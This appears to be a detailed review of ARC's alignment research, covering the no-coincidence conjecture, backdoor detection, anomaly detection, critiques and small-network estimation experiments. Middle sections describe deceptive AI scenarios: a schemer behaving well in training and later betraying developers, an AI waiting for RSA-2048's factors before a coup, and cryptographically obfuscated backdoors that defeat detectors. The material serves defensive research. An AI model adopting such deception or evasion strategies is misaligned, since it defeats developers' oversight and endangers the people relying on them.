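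When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such outputs. The chance that there are none is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits nevertheless have P for a simple reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the zeros at the end into ones.

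Neyman's conjecture is that there is a program V, called the verifier, that reads a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some π makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

V's running time and the length of π may grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit, which rules out checking every input.

Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that don't have P. Neyman gives an example in which it must. The circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in zeros, so such a circuit has P with probability about 37%. Nobody can point to anything that distinguishes the circuits that have P from those that don't, so V has to accept them all. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture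 would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input. Neyman dropped it because many kinds of deep random circuit give a constant output anyway, and because a verifier could succeed without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs.

Refuting the conjecture would require proving that every fast verifier either misses a circuit with P or accepts too many random ones. Neyman points out that the proof need not identify any particular circuit that a verifier misses. In ARC's experiments, small circuits with P had very obvious structure, but that is weak evidence about large ones. ARC might still find a verifier that works, but Neyman suspects that the conjecture, even if true, could never be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by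 sheer luck.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes a possible counterexample to the informal principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size divisible by four, but when Matolcsi was at ARC, the team looked for a simple argument for this and found none. The principle therefore commits ARC to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi called this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

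ARC writes that it might lose faith in explaining networks and change direction if its conjecture turned out to be false. A disproof would weaken the case for heuristic explanations, but it wouldn't show that every other kind of alignment algorithm fails in some plausible case.

### The conjecture for neural networks

Random neural networks do not always behave like random functions, so a property that would be a surprising coincidence in a circuit may be expected in a network. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) showed in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that for very wide random networks to give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, their activation function must be nonlinear and average to zero over a standard bell curve. Each neuron applies this function to the weighted sum of its inputs.

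The popular activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so its average is about 0.4. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, their correlation is 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. If the average is subtracted from ReLU, a correlation of 0.50 instead falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually approaches 0. Correlations also fall towards 0 with tanh, which already averages 0.

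Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence to be explained is that no input of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As stated, this property is too common. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of them, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of random networks. Checking only half of the outputs would fix this, because a random network would then have, on average, about 2^(n/2) inputs that make all the checked outputs negative.

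The independence result is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits, where the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small. A network might have to be exponentially wide to match that. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their networks are also untrained, whereas ARC needs explanations for networks that have gained a lot of structure through gradient descent.

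### When a defender can detect a backdoor

Even if every surprising behaviour has a short explanation, developers may not be able to find it. ARC's researchers studied this problem with backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat a deceptive model as similar to a backdoored one, because it acts like an aligned model except on the rare inputs that persuade it to defect. They define a game:

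1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which outputs 0 or 1, from some class of functions.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

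The order of the steps makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree on a single input, and there would be no way to tell which was the original and which was backdoored.

A defender with unlimited computing time wins with probability about 1 minus a constant times ε × VC. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The defender uses the suspect function to label random inputs, trains a new function on them, and repeats this many times. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on the given input, the defender reports a backdoor.

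Suppose f and f* differ on at most one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender trains each new function on about 200,000 examples, so there is at most a 20% chance that these include an input on which f and f* differ. A majority vote among the new functions removes most of the resulting errors, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

A model that defected often enough to make ε large would probably have been caught in training, which is encouraging. But the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that the defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy. New functions are unlikely to reproduce a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model would choose its own trigger by careful reasoning. If ordinary training produced that model, retraining might produce another deceptive one. The exact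 defence also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. If a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, the same kind of vote gives an efficient defence. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more steps down. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original, so the defender can report a backdoor whenever the given input reaches a very deep leaf.

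This defence is mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its answer, without running the function on other inputs. ARC would like defences of this kind for neural networks, but has few examples. One natural idea for logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this method, because on random inputs every gate receives each combination at least one time in eight.

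### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defence exists for logical circuits in general, assuming that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it does, and if two circuits of the same size do the same thing, no polynomial-time program can tell which of them the rewritten version came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

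The attacker's original function f uses a secret key K to compute a random-looking bit for each input. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the same bits for every other input but reveals nothing about the correct bit for x*. The backdoored function f* uses the punctured key and has the wrong bit for x* written into it. The attacker obfuscates both functions.

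The defender can't tell f from f* because both are indistinguishable from a third function, which has the punctured key and the correct bit for x*. This third function does exactly the same thing as f, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the bit for x*, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell which bit is correct. The defender therefore does almost no better than chance, even though the input they are given is the trigger.

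Neural networks can express essentially the same computations as these circuits. If a network's weights could contain any such computation, no efficient method that uses only the finished weights can reliably recognise a trigger in the worst case. As long as developers have only the weights, this is an objection to the worst-case standard itself, and it applies to interpretability as much as to heuristic explanations.

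Ordinary training would probably never produce such a precise construction, and the Alignment Research Center also considers it unlikely. But trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who study them, so a weaker, less deliberate kind of obfuscation could plausibly cause the approach to fail.

### Watching the network being trained

ARC's answer is to give the defender more information. Anyone with the original key K can compute the correct bit for x* and see that f* gives the wrong one. K is therefore a short piece of advice that exposes the backdoor, even though no efficient program can recover K from the finished circuit. The people who train a network have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe every step of training.

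In his overview for ARC, Mike Winer proposes recording each new structure as training adds it to the weights. He thinks reliably detecting deception in the worst case will require this. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle follows the same idea by giving the explainer the training algorithm's random seed.

Nobody has proved that this is enough. In the backdoor game, a defender with K knows exactly how to use it, whereas a training record is an enormous number of small changes to the weights. ARC has suggested studying a game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, but its paper proves nothing about that game. Winer says it would be "a huge red flag" if researchers kept failing to find good toy examples, in which they fully understand how to turn structure into advice.

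Matolcsi also raises a practical problem. A company might stop training models from scratch and only continue training a base model it made years earlier. Nobody could then observe the first part of the training. He thinks ARC might have to ask the company to start again, which would make the alignment tax much larger.

### Which facts need an explanation

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its larger plan. In 2025 he explained his reasons in three posts about obstacles in ARC's agenda, and ARC directed its readers to them. He gave the ambitious version of the plan roughly no chance of working, while his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He still thought that ARC deserved credit for having a plan and that its work might produce useful techniques.

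Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occurred together in its training data. The reasons they did so lie in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this fact without explaining it. But if the explanation may also include, unexplained, the fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will not expose a deceptive model. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts may be left unexplained.

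At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing one by scoring explanations and letting a search with limited compute find the best. Matolcsi doubted that the search would use its compute on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. But a search that rewards such connections might use all its compute rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never explain why the model behaves well.

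One commenter replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A network learns a useful mixture of memorised facts and general rules by reducing its loss, without being told which facts to memorise and which to derive. The commenter suggested that a good score for explanations might work the same way. Matolcsi objected that a network has to learn only what lowers its loss, and scheming need not affect the loss, since the schemer performs well in training either way. The search for explanations would therefore have to explain the scheming reliably while ignoring many other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

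In a 2025 reply, an ARC researcher first hoped to set empirical regularities aside and aim for a formal framework that works on neural networks. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that every realistic alignment application has to deal with empirical regularities, because any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from real data.

After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano replied in the comments that ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as an unexplained regularity. When Matolcsi wrote his posts, ARC was still willing to treat the value of a queen in chess that way. Christiano now found this alarming, because someone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact has no clear reason to demand an explanation for the model's honesty. He expects a mechanistic estimator to predict how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's win rate, and to do so more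 accurately than playing out games would.

He also dropped the idea that the search must choose what to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would use it to answer typical questions about the network, and would compute unstructured details itself. A very specific question might need extra advice, roughly as long as the question.

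If this works, it would answer Matolcsi's point about scheming, because the machinery a model uses to plan deception is part of its learned structure, whether or not it affects the loss. But it requires explaining everything the network has learned, which is a larger task than choosing what to explain. Christiano said the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious, but also bolder and easier to prove wrong.

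Facts about the outside world still have to come from data, and Christiano's rule is to prefer simple ones. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", and a small part of the network represents it. The claim that a particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should derive it from simpler facts. Christiano acknowledged that ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn. He proposed learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, reasoning that this would include anything the model could have learned. ARC hasn't tested this proposal, and Christiano thought it could wait until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

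These objections apply to heuristic explanations and might not apply to a different alignment algorithm. Christiano also limited what the worst-case standard itself covers when Matolcsi asked how an explanation could deal with an AI that builds another AI or hires people to do its work. He replied that even an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC could only try to give it good techniques, as it does for human researchers. ARC's agenda is meant to align systems in the current paradigm, not necessarily in every later one.

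### Deception for the usual reason

Matolcsi's other two posts are about the uses ARC had planned for explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) argues that a schemer may behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, since each is the best way to gain power at the time. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include seeking power, the detector misses the betrayal, but if it is narrow, the detector will raise a false alarm whenever the AI protects the diamond in a new way, a problem Christiano had already acknowledged.

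ARC accepted that it needed a way to tell such a defence from tampering. One idea was to predict what the cameras would show if some of the AI's actions were removed. If the AI had been defending the diamond, the cameras might show an empty vault, but they would still agree with one another. If it had been tampering with two cameras, removing its tampering with one would make them disagree.

Matolcsi considered experiments along these lines promising but saw little connection between them and heuristic explanations. He also described cases in which the test gives the wrong answer. If the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, so an honest AI looks guilty. ARC had no solution to this problem.

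Comparison with a trusted model might not help much either. ARC often assumed that developers had a safe but very slow model and wanted to know when a faster, untrusted one would disagree with it. Matolcsi gives the example of a chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search to explain why.

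Matolcsi's example against low probability estimation came from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody had found. An AI might decide to behave well until it sees the two factors and then attempt a coup. It can check the factors by multiplying them, so developers can't fool it with false ones. If they guess the factors at random, their chance of being right is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so small that training against it would hardly change the model. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated methods, but had not proposed any.

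A developer who wanted only to make failures rarer could reasonably ignore this trigger and still use the estimates to improve training. ARC can't ignore it under the worst-case standard, because the story is plausible and the model could wait for years. The example doesn't show that the standard is impossible to meet, since an anomaly detector might still catch the model when the factors appear, but ARC would then also need the detector to work.

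### A less ambitious programme

In a comment on Hilton's 2024 overview, Dmitry Vaintrob compared ARC's foundations to Stephen Wolfram's. He also recommended that ARC test its independence assumptions on real networks and collaborate more with other interpretability researchers. For example, an image network has to represent the random-looking texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no guess about which parts of that texture to treat as independent. Vaintrob feared that building so much on an untested foundation made ARC's ideas hard to combine with anyone else's.

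Hilton agreed that ARC had to balance persuading sceptics against acting on its own convictions, and said its research had been moving towards less specific assumptions. But he thought interpretability research had so far done little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this test was unfair, because by the same standard Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his theory to breed better crops.

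Vaintrob objected, more fundamentally, that a theory can be robust without covering every possible computation. An assumption that some quantity in a network is exactly zero is fragile, because a little training can make it false. Physicists often rely on assumptions that remain true under small changes and fail only after large, noticeable ones. Vaintrob expected a theory of networks based on such assumptions to be more elegant and more useful than one that assumes nothing.

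This challenges the worst-case standard as ARC now applies it, because the main version of the matching sampling principle has to hold for every setting of a network's parameters. It is less of a challenge to the method Christiano described in 2021, under which a builder may assume that networks have some robust property as long as nobody can tell a plausible story in which training destroys it.

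Vaintrob later withdrew part of the criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*. Even after three months at ARC, Vaintrob had seen no good reason to combine logic and statistics in a single theory of explanation, but found one in a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output 0 because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true, which is a logical reason. Another might output more 1s than 0s because its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates, which is a statistical reason. A theory meant to explain every surprising circuit must therefore cover both kinds of reason.

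Vaintrob still thought that the most ambitious version of the principle was bound to fail. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the reasons for some circuits' behaviour will be impossible to find, and cryptography can hide others from anyone without a key. Mathematicians make progress despite Gödel's theorem by working on problems that have answers. Vaintrob advised ARC to do the same by asking fewer universal questions about logic and cryptography and running more experiments on particular systems.

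## What ARC's estimators can and cannot do so far

Since 2025 ARC has tested the matching sampling principle on specific systems, starting with ones simple enough to analyse on paper. It has found mechanistic estimators that roughly match or beat sampling for several kinds of random system and for trained networks with up to 32 parameters, but it has not found one for a trained network with 432 parameters.

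### Random half-spaces and other random products

A flat cut through the origin divides space into two half-spaces. ARC's first problem was to estimate what fraction of all directions lies in all of k random half-spaces. If v₁, …, vₖ are random unit vectors in n dimensions, this is the probability that a random direction x has vₜ · x ≥ 0 for every t. It is also the probability that k neurons with random weights all fire on the same input.

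Each half-space contains half of all directions, so the answer would be 2⁻ᵏ if they were independent. But two half-spaces that face in similar directions overlap more than independent ones would. Eric Neyman's 2025 progress report for ARC describes an estimator that accounts for these overlaps. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x is in half-space t and 0 otherwise. Then the product h₁(x)h₂(x)…hₖ(x) is 1 only for directions in all k half-spaces. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and after each step replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree. At the end it computes the final polynomial's average exactly, without testing individual directions.

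The calculation is short for two half-spaces and polynomials of degree 1. If each coordinate of x follows a standard bell curve, the closest linear approximation to h₁ is ½ + 0.399(v₁ · x). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging over x gives

¼ + (v₁ · v₂)/2π

In 100 dimensions, v₁ · v₂ is typically about 0.1 in size. If it is 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the true probability is 0.26594. Treating the half-spaces as independent gives 0.25.

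A larger compute budget allows a higher degree. ARC uses the largest degree d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples the competing sampling method may use. With n = 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 samples allows degree 2. Computing each approximation fast enough was a large part of the difficulty. ARC did it by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, a standard set suited to bell curves.

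The method relies on the half-spaces facing in random directions. ARC has no general solution for vectors drawn from a lopsided distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same approach to other averages of products. One example is counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause has three parts, such as "A or B or not C", and an assignment of true or false to each variable is a solution if it satisfies every clause. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, so a first guess for k clauses is that (7/8)ᵏ of all assignments are solutions. The estimator improves on this by multiplying in the clauses one by one. It can't keep everything about the partial product, so it uses the known distribution of the remaining clauses to keep the information most likely to affect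 the final average.

For half-spaces and 3-SAT, ARC's methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. The methods are less advanced for the permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s. Neyman's report had also listed the permanents of random tables of +1s and −1s among the solved problems, but ARC later found this case trivial. The permanent of a 10 × 10 table is the sum of 3,628,800 products. Each product is +1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others, so their average is typically within about 0.0005 of zero. Estimating that average from 10,000 of the products typically gives an error of about 0.01, so guessing zero is more accurate.

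Most of these results cover fully random systems. One method, written up by Mike Winer, goes part of the way towards the worst case by letting an adversary choose the sizes of certain coefficients in the problem, as long as their signs are random.

### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

ARC next turned to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The network's width, n, is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, as a developer does before training, and estimate the average output over random inputs. The estimator receives the weights and must estimate the average for that particular network, which is harder than estimating the average across random networks.

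The estimator carries summary statistics of the activations, called cumulants, from layer to layer, without ever running the network on an input. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for an exact bell curve and measure departures from it, such as lopsidedness. K is the highest order that the estimator tracks.

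With K = 2, it handles each layer in two steps:

1. **Weighted sums.** If the previous layer's outputs have means μ and covariances Σ, and W is the table of weights, the sums have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. This step adds no new error.
2. **Activation function.** The estimator treats each sum as a bell curve and computes its mean and variance after the ReLU. To get the covariance of two neurons, it multiplies their old covariance by a factor for each neuron. The factor is ½ for a neuron whose sum has a mean of zero.

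Suppose two first-layer sums are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A second-layer neuron subtracts half of the second output from the first, so its sum has mean 0.199 and variance 0.426. A bell curve with that mean and variance averages 0.372 after a ReLU, but the true average is 0.323.

The estimate is 15% too high because a sum of only two such outputs is far from a bell curve. A sum of several hundred is much closer, which is why the method suits wide networks. Tracking third-order cumulants reduces the remaining error but requires computing far more numbers. Each layer of a network of width 256 has 256 means, 65,536 covariance entries and about 16.8 million third-order entries.

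Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of any fixed depth and width n, the basic algorithm can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. Storing the higher-order cumulants more compactly cuts the time to order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². At a width of 1,000, that is a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proofs apply as the width grows without limit and cover only polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, though the researchers expect to extend the proofs to it.

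The version of cumulant propagation that ARC introduced in 2022 lacked some details that turned out to be essential. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the researchers found them only because they had set out to beat sampling. One is that a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, stays around 1 however wide the network is, while the covariance between two different neurons shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the width. The estimator can therefore safely drop higher powers of the covariance between different neurons but not higher powers of a variance, so it has to handle variances separately. When the researchers removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer kept up with sampling.

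They also measured the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight, their error was higher than sampling's once K reached 4. These comparisons count operations, and ARC says its unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

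The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test for whether the neuron's sum exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Their algorithm used about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, which would make sampling somewhat useful down to a probability of about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still below 30% at around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 100 times lower than that. However, the rare output in these tests is only a large number from an untrained network.

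The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so developers can also use it to train networks. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering an estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

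### Why the method weakens with depth

Unlike sampling, cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as a network gets deeper, because each layer's estimates depend on the approximate results from the layer before and the errors build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4, and their measurements roughly follow that pattern.

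In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants (a higher K) can increase the error. A commenter on Eric Neyman's report pointed out that many of the series behind these methods are asymptotic, meaning that the first few terms improve an estimate but the full series doesn't converge. The commenter expected this to matter at larger compute budgets.

Wu and colleagues believe there is an estimator whose error doesn't grow with depth, but they haven't found it. They also don't know how to match sampling on narrow networks when the error tolerance is very small. Neyman's report describes random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, as a much harder case. Reusing weights can create structure that is very unlikely in an ordinary random network, and Neyman thought solving this case might be a large step towards the full principle.

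### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle a trained network uses one with a single, very wide hidden layer. The layer's incoming weights are random, but training sets its outgoing weights. The first problem is to find an estimator that, given suitable advice, matches sampling for every possible choice of outgoing weights. The second is to find an explainer that produces this advice from a record of the training, in time proportional to the record's length.

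Cumulant propagation doesn't work here because it assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, and training can make that false. For example, suppose two hidden neurons output ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Subtracting the second from the first gives the linear function z, while adding them cancels the linear parts and leaves |z|. With enough random neurons, training can cancel most of the simple parts and keep complicated ones.

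Neyman's solution treats the sum going into the output neuron as a polynomial in the inputs. Its coefficients determine all the cumulants of that sum, and those determine the network's average output. The estimator needs two things:

- **The coefficients.** ARC puts these in the advice. They fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples allowed to the competing method. ARC also believes that an explainer could learn them alongside gradient descent.
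- **The cumulants.** Each is an infinite sum over ways of combining the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a hidden layer that is merely large, it needs a faster method, and ARC had only part of one in November 2025.

Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. It would also not cover deeper networks or those whose first layer is trained. Its main value is as an example of the whole "train and explain" scheme.

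### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC turned to very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means giving a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. ARC considers a network fully understood when the explanation's total surprise, in bits, is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

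The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number, which in this case is the smaller of the two. The network has two hidden neurons, which it updates after each number, and two outputs, one for each position. Its answer is the position with the larger output, and it is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

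ARC's analysis suggested how to build a perfect version by hand. After the first number, x₀, the hidden neurons hold a = ReLU(x₀) and b = ReLU(−x₀). After the second number, x₁, they hold ReLU(b − a + x₁) and ReLU(a − b − x₁). The output for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the output for the second position is the reverse. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the hidden neurons go from (3, 0) to (0, 2), and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

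The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are slightly off. The difference between its two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons fire. There are six regions in the plane of possible inputs, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of them, whichever coefficient is larger pushes the answer in the right direction, so the network is always correct. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore slightly tilted from the line x₀ = x₁. The inputs it gets wrong lie in thin wedges with a total angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is

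1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure the accuracy this well, while ARC's calculation took a handful of operations. The surprise in the explanation comes from everything ARC had to check about the weights:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
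| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The explanation predicts the accuracy almost exactly, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions almost equal.

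Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. ARC's next example is a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to avoid checking each region separately. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than they were for the smaller one.

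The network with 432 parameters reads 10 numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what five of the neurons do. One holds roughly the largest of the earlier numbers, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Others use the maximum of the list with one entry left out, which helps find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 5, 7, leaving out 9 gives a maximum of 7, the second-largest, while leaving out any other number gives 9. ARC built a network by hand with 22 neurons of this kind, and it is right 99% of the time.

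The trained network has only 16 neurons, but most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC could not untangle. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC could not calculate how the approximation errors affect the answer. A human reader would learn a good deal from this analysis, but ARC could not use it to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. ARC expects that a solution will have to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the region-by-region method, mostly by algorithm.

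ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically and match the error of sampling at the same compute. To prevent a lucky guess from winning, it proposed testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. Several readers have since tried to interpret the network. In comments, one reported a simple formula that fits four of the neurons well, and another claimed to have worked out how the hidden neurons encode the position of the second-largest number. ARC asked the second reader whether this could be used to estimate the accuracy, and the reader posted further analysis but no estimate. There appears to be no public solution. ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, even though language models can easily do the task the network was trained for.

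### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC also ran a public contest on random networks, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants had to write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

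The organisers changed the networks between rounds. The figures come from the contest page and from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or deadline in 2026 | Opened 28 May | Opened 18 June | Closed 17 October |
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
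| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | – | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. An entry's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, or by one half if it used less than half. Lower scores were better.

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The most detailed account of them is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), in which an entrant summarised other participants' write-ups with the help of a language model. Its figures are participants' own claims or readings from the public leaderboard, and the organisers' final tests on new networks could change the ranking.

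Many of the documented entries replace random inputs with evenly spread ones. Doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so only the input's direction matters. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same fixed set of directions, chosen to cover the sphere evenly. Other entrants combined such sets with programs that skip neurons that stay at zero in a trial run, which saves compute for more inputs.

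| Phase 1 method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's estimator without sampling | 16.5 |
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's evenly spread inputs | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi's evenly spread inputs with a cumulant-based correction | 0.9 |
| First place on the public leaderboard in August | 0.18 |

Most of these gains came from choosing inputs better and running the network with less compute. A fixed set of directions does not depend on the network's weights. Using one involves little or no randomness, but it still relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like the tested ones, so under ARC's working definition it is closer to sampling than to mechanistic estimation.

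Some entrants did use the weights. Team Puffi used cumulants to estimate activations at the ninth layer, then used the difference between these estimates and the sampled values to correct the final answer, which lowered the error by about 18%. The team also built an estimator that does not use sampling, an improved form of cumulant propagation with some constants fitted to other random networks. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's method with K = 3, but still about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs on the same networks.

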